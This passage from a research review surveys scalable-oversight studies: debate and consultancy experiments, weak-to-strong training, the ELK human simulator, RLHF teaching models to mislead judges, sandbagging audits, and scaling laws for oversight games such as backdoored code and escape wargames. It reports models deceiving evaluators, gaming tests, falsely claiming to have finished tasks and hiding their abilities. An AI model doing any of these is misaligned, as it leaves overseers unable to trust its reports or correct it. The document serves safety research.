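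When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Consultancy may therefore have done well only because the consultant was bad at deceiving people.

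*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better debates out of GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 arguments for each turn and having a model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. Software marked which quotations came from the story. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. They spent five weeks refining the procedure, then collected 953 judgements over another four weeks.

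The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than in Bowman and colleagues' trial. In one form of the debate, discarding judgements below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining answers were correct.

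They then varied how persuasive the arguing models were. More persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is a problem for a supervisor who talks to one assistant, as the participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial did, if that assistant argues for a wrong answer.

Debate's advantage may come partly from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, the model judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. On hard questions, it was right 65.7% and 62.0% of the time. Rebuttals seem to help a little on hard questions, but accuracy was low with either method.

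### Missing information and missing ability

In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the judge is weaker only because the researchers have hidden a text. The judge can still understand the evidence once somebody presents it. A judge who had the story and enough time to read it would not need supervision methods. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who have read the story would get about 92.5% of the study's questions right.

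A gap in ability is different because the researchers have no missing information to give the judge. Someone can have every line of a mathematical proof in front of them and still not follow it. In a debate about that proof, both sides could quote it accurately, and the judge would still have to work out which side understood it. A verified quotation can settle what happened in a story, but not whether an experiment could have detected scheming. Khan and colleagues say their positive results are limited to debates in which the judge can verify evidence. Without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

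Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both information and capability. They used artificial sandwiching, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater or consultant and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judges. In three of the nine tasks, they hid an article from the judge. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same material as the debater or consultant, so a weaker judge was at a disadvantage only because it was less capable.

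Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. A more demanding test is whether judges do better with debate than without help. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did. All the judges did better still on those tasks when they read the article themselves.

The results were much weaker on the text tasks where the judge and debaters had the same material. Debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone, and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not statistically significant. These two are the most relevant judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but still capable enough to follow them. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than without it. So the large gains in the studies of hidden stories may be weak evidence of how well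 a judge can supervise a system that reasons better than it does. However, Kenton and colleagues had not trained the models to debate or to judge debates, and they think such training might improve the results.

In another experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The judges were equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a model on such judgements would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the consultant's choice, the judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

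Kenton and colleagues compare this kind of consultancy to the chats in Bowman and colleagues' trial. The participants in that trial must have done more than follow the assistant, since they outscored it by a wide margin. They were often better at reasoning than the assistant, so they could spot its reasoning errors. Kenton and colleagues' weaker judges lacked that advantage.

### Newer studies with people

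Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong opinions about the stories because they hadn't read them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already held strong opinions, using claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy more among judges with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. The gain from debate was about 7 points, compared with 28 in Khan and colleagues' study. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but debate probably helps less when the judge isn't missing a particular text.

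People could still supervise a model reasonably well if they found true arguments more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that whether they do depends on what they already believe. When people had little confidence in their own answer, models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to persuade of false claims. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Anyone supervising research beyond their own understanding would presumably start with little confidence or with unjustified confidence.

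People can also make mistakes when they check a claim. Some mathematical proofs about debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, and show only that a protocol needs few of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Both rates would be hard to measure for superhuman research.

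Other recent work still uses a model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels for training a stronger model, which was debate's original purpose. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at the same skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

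Models have also improved since 2022, when the assistant scored clearly below the experts on both MMLU and QuALITY. By 2024, a model judge that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' two-option questions correctly, the same figure that Michael and colleagues had estimated for people. The best models have since reached about 90% on MMLU. Current models therefore no longer fall between non-experts and experts on these two tasks. Researchers can still hide the story or tell the model to defend a wrong answer, and they can still use an answer key as the final measure. But a sandwiching experiment in Cotra's sense now needs harder tasks, on which experts still do better than the model.

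### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) proposes a way to use experts whose knowledge is too narrow to give the right answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the illness is not heart disease. The method assigns each possible answer to a specialist in the relevant field. For each question, it picks one specialist at random and asks only whether their option is correct. The reply is usually no, which rules out only that option.

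These replies are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose a question has K options, and a specialist has ruled out one of the wrong ones at random. A correct answer from the system always avoids the excluded option. A wrong answer matches it with a probability of 1 in K − 1. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option, then:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

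With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on full answers, and at 70% accuracy it takes nearly four times as many labels to reach the same precision. The researchers use medical and financial questions as a proof of concept, and use the estimate instead of ordinary accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents.

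The method depends on specialists correctly ruling out options. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so with ten options, an error of 1 percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by 9 points. The method also requires a list of options that contains the correct answer. A medical test can provide one, but a new scientific question usually doesn't come with one. A supervisor can use the method to estimate how often the system is right overall, but can't confirm a particular answer unless the specialist for that option happens to be the one asked.

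## Do weak models make the kinds of mistakes human supervisors would make?

The supervisors in sandwiching experiments are people, so their mistakes are human ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is a small language model, and the student's success depends on how easily it can copy that model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this ease of copying first among the ways their design differs from the problem it is meant to represent. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from text that people wrote. If such a model is trained on flawed human labels, it might simply learn to give the answers its supervisors would give, and do no better than they do even if it knows more.

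The more easily a student model can predict its supervisor's answers, the more likely it is to learn those answers instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Pretraining gave the students in their experiments a lot of practice at predicting people but none aimed at predicting small models, and Burns and colleagues think this difference may inflate today's results.

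### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described the worry with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account.

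The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can draw on everything the predictor has worked out. Its training covers only simple cases, in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and expresses it in terms people use.
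- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When a trick is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it also fits the mistakes.

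Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible way to fail is enough to rule a method out. They don't estimate how likely a human simulator is. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on simple cases would answer harder questions honestly.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposed solutions, includes the idea of training a reporter to be useless for predicting what people will believe. For example, another model could try to predict people's beliefs from the reporter's internal activity, and the reporter would be penalized if that model succeeded. But people are right about most ordinary questions, so an honest reporter's activity would also reveal a good deal about what they believe.

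### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two supervisors each label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 800 right. Each trains a copy of the same student, which would score 95% if trained on correct labels.

The first supervisor's 200 errors follow no pattern, so nothing about a question predicts whether the supervisor got it wrong. A student that answers as truthfully as it can will contradict most of the wrong labels, but no other rule fits the labels better. The student could match more of them only by memorising them, which would not help with new questions. Given enough data, it should score close to 95%, for a PGR close to 1.

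The second supervisor believes any claim that contains a precise statistic, and all 200 of its errors come from accepting false claims of this kind. A student that answers every question truthfully will match 800 of the 1,000 labels, while one that accepts every claim with a precise statistic and answers the other questions truthfully will match all of them. Training therefore rewards the student for accepting the statistics. If it learns to do so, it will score 80% on new questions, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR will be 0.

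The supervisor's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well the student will do. Most real supervisors probably make both kinds of error, and their students can correct the random ones more easily.

Even the second student might not learn to trust statistics. EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong training as Bayesian: the student starts with a prior from pretraining and updates it on the labels. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but the prior favours the truth. This could explain why students in Burns and colleagues' experiments often improved at first and then got worse, as the labels accumulated and outweighed the prior.

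The student's initial leaning might be different with human supervisors. Human misconceptions appear all over the internet, while very little text records the peculiar errors of a small language model, so a student has little basis for predicting those errors. A student trained on text full of human misconceptions may need only a few labels to learn to give the answers people believe.

### How far students copy small models

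Burns and colleagues measured copying as the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a student that always answered correctly would agree with it on 80% of the questions. Agreement of 90% would mean that the student repeated at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. Under plain training, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

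Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to learn a complicated pattern of errors. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited. If so, larger students did better partly because they had trouble fitting their supervisors' errors, and future models may not have the same trouble with human errors.

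The confidence loss further reduced agreement between students and supervisors, mainly because students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also varied the type of error. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal representation of the SciQ science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to a supervisor's own labels, the student removed the random errors but kept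 the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model would have got wrong. Each time, they flipped the labels on a different set of questions: the longest, the shortest, a random selection, those the strong model was least sure about, or those it was confidently right about. PGR varied widely, although the labels were equally accurate every time. When the errors were on the longest questions, the strong model learned to copy them much faster than it did a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout training.

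In the third experiment, the researchers made copying as easy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked the student for its own. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss reinforces the student's own answer, which by then was probably a copy of the supervisor's.

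This is an extreme case, because the supervisor's opinion was stated in the question. A student trained by people would have to infer their opinions and would sometimes get them wrong. Human supervisors' errors are probably easier to copy than a small model's, but harder to copy than those of a supervisor whose answer is given in the question. How easy they are to copy depends on what human errors are like, and Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to pick errors that make the student look good.

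### How people's mistakes compare with models' mistakes

If models and people made the same mistakes, a small model would be a fair substitute for a human supervisor. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 exam questions in subjects such as biology, mathematics and reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each four-option question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average.

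When a model answered incorrectly, it often picked the wrong answer that students chose most often. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did this about 52% of the time and larger models up to 59%, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. But the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options were only moderately correlated with how often students chose them. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when the models picked a letter, and below 0.2 when Liu and colleagues measured how likely the models were to write out each answer.

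Some of this overlap may mean only that both people and models found one wrong option more plausible than the others. The comparison also covers which wrong option a model chose, not which questions it got wrong. Burns and colleagues' language tasks had only two possible answers, so supervisors' errors could differ only in which questions they got wrong.

People and models don't always find the same questions hard. Burns and colleagues note that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. They also had GPT-4 rate how hard questions were, and compared its ratings with human ratings and with small models' confidence. The three measures agreed fairly well on mathematics but much less on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

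These differences could make human errors easier or harder to copy. If human errors were close to random, a student could correct most of them, and the results of today's experiments would be too pessimistic. There is some evidence that people's errors are less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

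This makes a considerable difference when several supervisors label the same question. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and any two of them have correlation r, then averaging their forecasts leaves this share of a single forecaster's squared error:

remaining share = r + (1 − r) ÷ n

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, about 85% of the error remains, while for three people with a correlation of 0.2, about 47% remains. Adding more people reduces this further, but never below 20%, because they all share that part of the error.

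Other comparisons also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models they tested were both wrong on a four-option question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. At least one of the 15 models in a majority vote was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Several small models are therefore a poor substitute for a group of human reviewers, who would probably disagree more.

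But human errors are not random either. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examined the mistakes people made when labelling two standard sets of images. The mistakes depended on what was in the image, with people tending to confuse things that looked similar. These mistakes differed substantially from the artificial errors researchers often use to test training methods, and the same methods performed very differently on the two. A student model that can recognize what an image contains can in principle learn which images people get wrong.

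When many people vote on a label, the errors that remain are the ones most people make, and these are probably the easiest to predict from human text. So pooling human labels could remove the random errors that a student model would not have learned anyway and leave the ones it can copy. Reviewers who consult the same AI system may also share its mistakes. This may be one reason combining votes helped so little on the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' trial, where all participants used the same assistant.

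Human supervisors of AI research would presumably make both random and systematic errors. A tired reviewer might miss a coding error, which a student model could hardly predict. But if every reviewer trusts a test because the whole field uses it, the student could learn about that trust from the published literature before it was trained on any labels.

### Mistakes the student shares and mistakes it can predict

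A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake because it would have made the same mistake anyway, or because it has learned that the supervisor makes it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied shared mistakes. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

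similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

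Goel and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students improved more on tasks where their errors before training were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity was the cause.

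Part of the explanation may be that supervisors know things their students do not. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weak supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. Students trained by the supervisor answered 42% of these correctly. The researchers attribute this to the supervisor passing on knowledge, though some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely produce exactly the same mistakes. If supervisors do pass on knowledge, the usual ceiling in a PGR calculation is too low.

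This is a reason to think that human supervisors might do better than the experiments suggest. People know things that models don't, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that their errors only partly overlap. Two language models may have less to teach each other. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. (They compared models of similar accuracy, so this doesn't conflict with the finding that large students diverge from much smaller supervisors.)

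However, a student that doesn't share a mistake may still be able to predict it. For example, a model can correctly label a popular belief as false and also predict that most people hold it. The students in today's experiments share some of their supervisors' errors but seem to be bad at predicting the rest. A superhuman model might share few human errors but predict nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues' measure, taken before training, can't detect this ability because it compares the two models' answers and doesn't test whether the student can predict its supervisor's errors.

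Shared mistakes also affect experiments that replace the human judge with a model, as artificial sandwiching does. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A human judge would have different blind spots, so a model judge may miss errors that people would catch and catch others that people would miss.

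### Training on human labels

Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. The children would label questions to which adults know the answers, and the researchers would check whether the results resembled those from a small model's supervision. No well-known published study has used this test, either with children or with adults of similarly limited knowledge. The preference data in the original study came from people, but the researchers treated their choices as the correct answers and used a small model as the supervisor.

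The closest comparison comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a pretrained model could learn a task without outside labels. The method gives a few questions random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. It searches for a set in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

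For comparison, Wen and colleagues also gave models labels from real people. In one task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled 100 test examples and were right 60% of the time. With correct labels, the model reached about 80%, much better than the people. It also reached about 80% with labels it had chosen itself, but did worse when prompted with human labels.

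This resembles weak-to-strong training with a human supervisor, but it doesn't show whether the model copied human errors. The prompt contained only 48 human labels, and 53.8% of them were correct, little better than chance. Labels that poor would have taught the model very little even if their errors had been random.

On Alpaca, a set of preference data in which people choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the self-chosen labels also did substantially better than human ones. Each human training label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. If individual errors were random, a student model with enough labels should be able to overcome them. But the researchers used only as many examples as fit in the model's context, about 160 on this task, which may be too few.

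Wen and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, bear more directly on the human simulator. Popular beliefs form a fairly coherent set of answers too, so the method could have settled on what most people would say. Instead, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did about as well with the method as with correct labels. This suggests that truth can be at least as salient to a model as popular opinion. But many texts explain why common misconceptions are wrong, and the questions had been public for several years. The model may therefore have learned the answers from people, which it couldn't do for a mistake that everybody still makes.

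Developers can't avoid human errors simply by doing without human labels. Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their label-free method did no better than chance, because the model had no way to know about this preference. When a model can't work out what people want, someone has to tell it, and the labels they provide can contain mistakes.

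The test with weak human supervisors would not be hard to set up. Liu and colleagues' exam questions already come with records of how often students chose each option. Researchers could train one student model on labels drawn from these records and another on labels from a small model with the same accuracy, then compare their PGR and the share of their supervisors' errors that each repeated. They could also train a model on the most common human answer to each question, to see whether errors that people share are easier to copy. Children's answers might be less informative, because models have read far more text by adults than by eight-year-olds and may predict children's mistakes less accurately than those of the adults who would supervise them.

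## What changes if the stronger model misleads its supervisor?

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student may copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it has no incentive to make mistakes that the supervisor will miss. Burns and colleagues used base models as students, which had no goal that a wrong answer could serve. The supervisor produces all its labels before the student's training begins and never receives the student's answers, so training doesn't reward the student for a persuasive wrong answer.

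In sandwiching experiments, the supervisor sees the model's output. In some of the debate and consultancy studies, a model argued for a wrong answer, but the researchers had instructed it to.

Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is true. PGR measures only truthfulness, so a student with a low PGR may not know the answers, may have learned its supervisor's errors, or may be withholding what it knows.

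### What each kind of misleading would break

A model can mislead people without planning to if its training rewards it for pleasing the judge. When people approve wrong answers, training reinforces the features that earned the approval, including any that made the errors hard to see. This would undermine the inner loop of a sandwiching experiment, because the non-experts' belief that the model performs well would no longer be good evidence that it does. In a weak-to-strong experiment, it would corrupt the labels if the supervisor graded the student's own work instead of labelling a fixed set of questions.

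If the strong model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability, researchers can't measure what it can do. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the large model could reach 90%, so the true PGR is 0.33. If the large model also holds back when researchers train it on correct answers, and scores only 72%, they will calculate a PGR of 0.83. Sandbagging would also spoil the final comparison in a sandwiching experiment between the non-experts' results and what the model does under expert supervision.

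Scheming would undermine the final test. Bowkis and colleagues count a model as scheming only if it has a hidden objective, so an isolated case of cheating doesn't qualify. A scheming student could answer every test question correctly, get a PGR of 1, and behave differently on work that nobody can check. In a sandwiching experiment, the experts would confirm that the answers were good. The researchers would then credit their supervision method, even though defeating it on those questions might not have served the model's hidden objective.

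### Training on human approval

Bowman and colleagues' trial left open whether a model trained on people's judgements would learn to exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by training two models of about 7 billion parameters with ordinary RLHF, without instructing them to deceive.

One model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. Another model wrote programs for problems in APPS, a set of coding challenges. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest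 tests for the problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the results in per cent, except for the first row, which is in percentage points.

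| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before RLHF | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after RLHF | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

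After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of them. In the first column, people were wrong more than half the time. The models' wrong answers had become more coherent and harder to check. Less effort doesn't explain the decline in people's accuracy, because the readers used the full three minutes for both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

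Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that a supervisor who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may accidentally train a model to mislead.

The time limits probably made the effect larger, since the readers had the story in front of them and might have found the truth with another half hour. Extra time would help less if the supervisor could not understand the work.

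Newer models also misreport their work. According to Bowkis and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards (safety reports released with new models), Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released later models. AI agents have also cheated while doing alignment research, as in the Anthropic experiment on mathematics problems.

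Impossible tasks make false claims easy to catch, because any report of success must be wrong. But figures from these tasks don't measure how often the models misreport ordinary work, where a false claim may be harder to spot. They also don't show that the models are scheming, because a model that has learned that reports of success earn approval would make the same false claims as one pursuing a hidden objective.

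### Errors where the supervisor cannot check

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student's errors are concentrated where its supervisor lacks knowledge. If they are, a supervisor who can check only some of the answers can't assume that the rest are about as good.

The experiments began with ordinary weak-to-strong training. A small model learned from 4,000 human-labelled examples to pick the less harmful of two replies, then labelled another 4,000 examples for a larger model. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, with further tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

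The researchers then gave the student a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, they rewarded it directly for harmful choices. In a more realistic version, they also trained it on 4,000 examples of helpful replies. To find the errors that the second goal introduced, they compared this student with a copy trained on harmlessness alone and looked at the test questions that only the copy got right.

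To establish what each model knew, they trained both the small and the large model on correct labels. A model counted as knowing the answer if it gave the correct reply at least 75% confidence. The researchers then calculated what they call a deception score:

deception score = new errors on questions that only the strong model knows ÷ all new errors

If the second goal causes 200 new errors and 60 of them are on questions the strong model can answer and the weak one can't, the score is 0.3. When the models acted as reward models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose as the capability gap widened.

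A high score doesn't prove deception. A stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so a larger share of its errors would fall in this area even if they were spread at random. If 30% of questions fell in this area, random errors would give a score of about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that the score grew faster than the area, especially when they rewarded harmful choices directly. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

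But a simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are uncertain or wrong where it lacks knowledge, so they do little to train the student toward the right answer. A second goal can then change the student's answer more easily, even if the student has no information about what its supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in a test without a second goal, where they couldn't separate deception from the effect of bad labels.

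Either explanation is a problem for the supervisor, because spot checks overstate the student's quality when its errors are concentrated outside the supervisor's knowledge. Training only on labels that were correct and confident didn't solve the problem. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the deception scores, but they remained substantial. The scores fell perhaps because the intermediate model's knowledge covered some of what the original supervisor's did not.

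### Ability that a model does not show

To test whether training can undo sandbagging, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

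On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one type of problem also unlocked the model's ability on other types, even those locked with a different password.

Good demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far short of its own ability, however many answers it trained on. This is a weak-to-strong experiment with a student that underperforms, and its partial success is typical of such experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may not reliably reveal abilities beyond those of the people who write the demonstrations.

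Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but someone must be able to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. In mathematics, it did much worse when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce. A model that sandbags thoroughly could cause the same problem.

Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than a password lock. The lock is a simple rule that researchers usually add at the end of training. When they built the lock into small models from the start, unlocking still worked but took two to four times as much data.

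*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) made the test more realistic by not telling the investigators which models were underperforming. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and the blue team had to work out which ones sandbagged.

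In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labeling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The red team had made underperformance look like ordinary inability. Probes for deception detected one of the sandbagging models on many tasks but also raised false alarms.

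In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But some of the harmless models also improved, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether there is any.

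The demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than the models under investigation. Demonstrations from other tests, where the models had not been sandbagging, didn't work. So the method needs at least one correct answer to the kind of task the model is sandbagging. An expert can write one for a benchmark question, but perhaps nobody can for research beyond human ability. A flawed demonstration might teach the model to perform at the level of the person who wrote it.

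### Oversight across a wider capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model grows stronger. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to mislead or escape and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess uses to predict results from the difference between two ratings:

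overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer's chance falls to about 9%.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in every game, and compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

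| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games. So none of the four estimates is very reassuring at this gap, and success generally falls further as the gap widens.

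The games differ in how much each side gains from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In the code game, the opponents gained more than the overseers because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked, though the working flaws were no harder to notice. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing oversight methods in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

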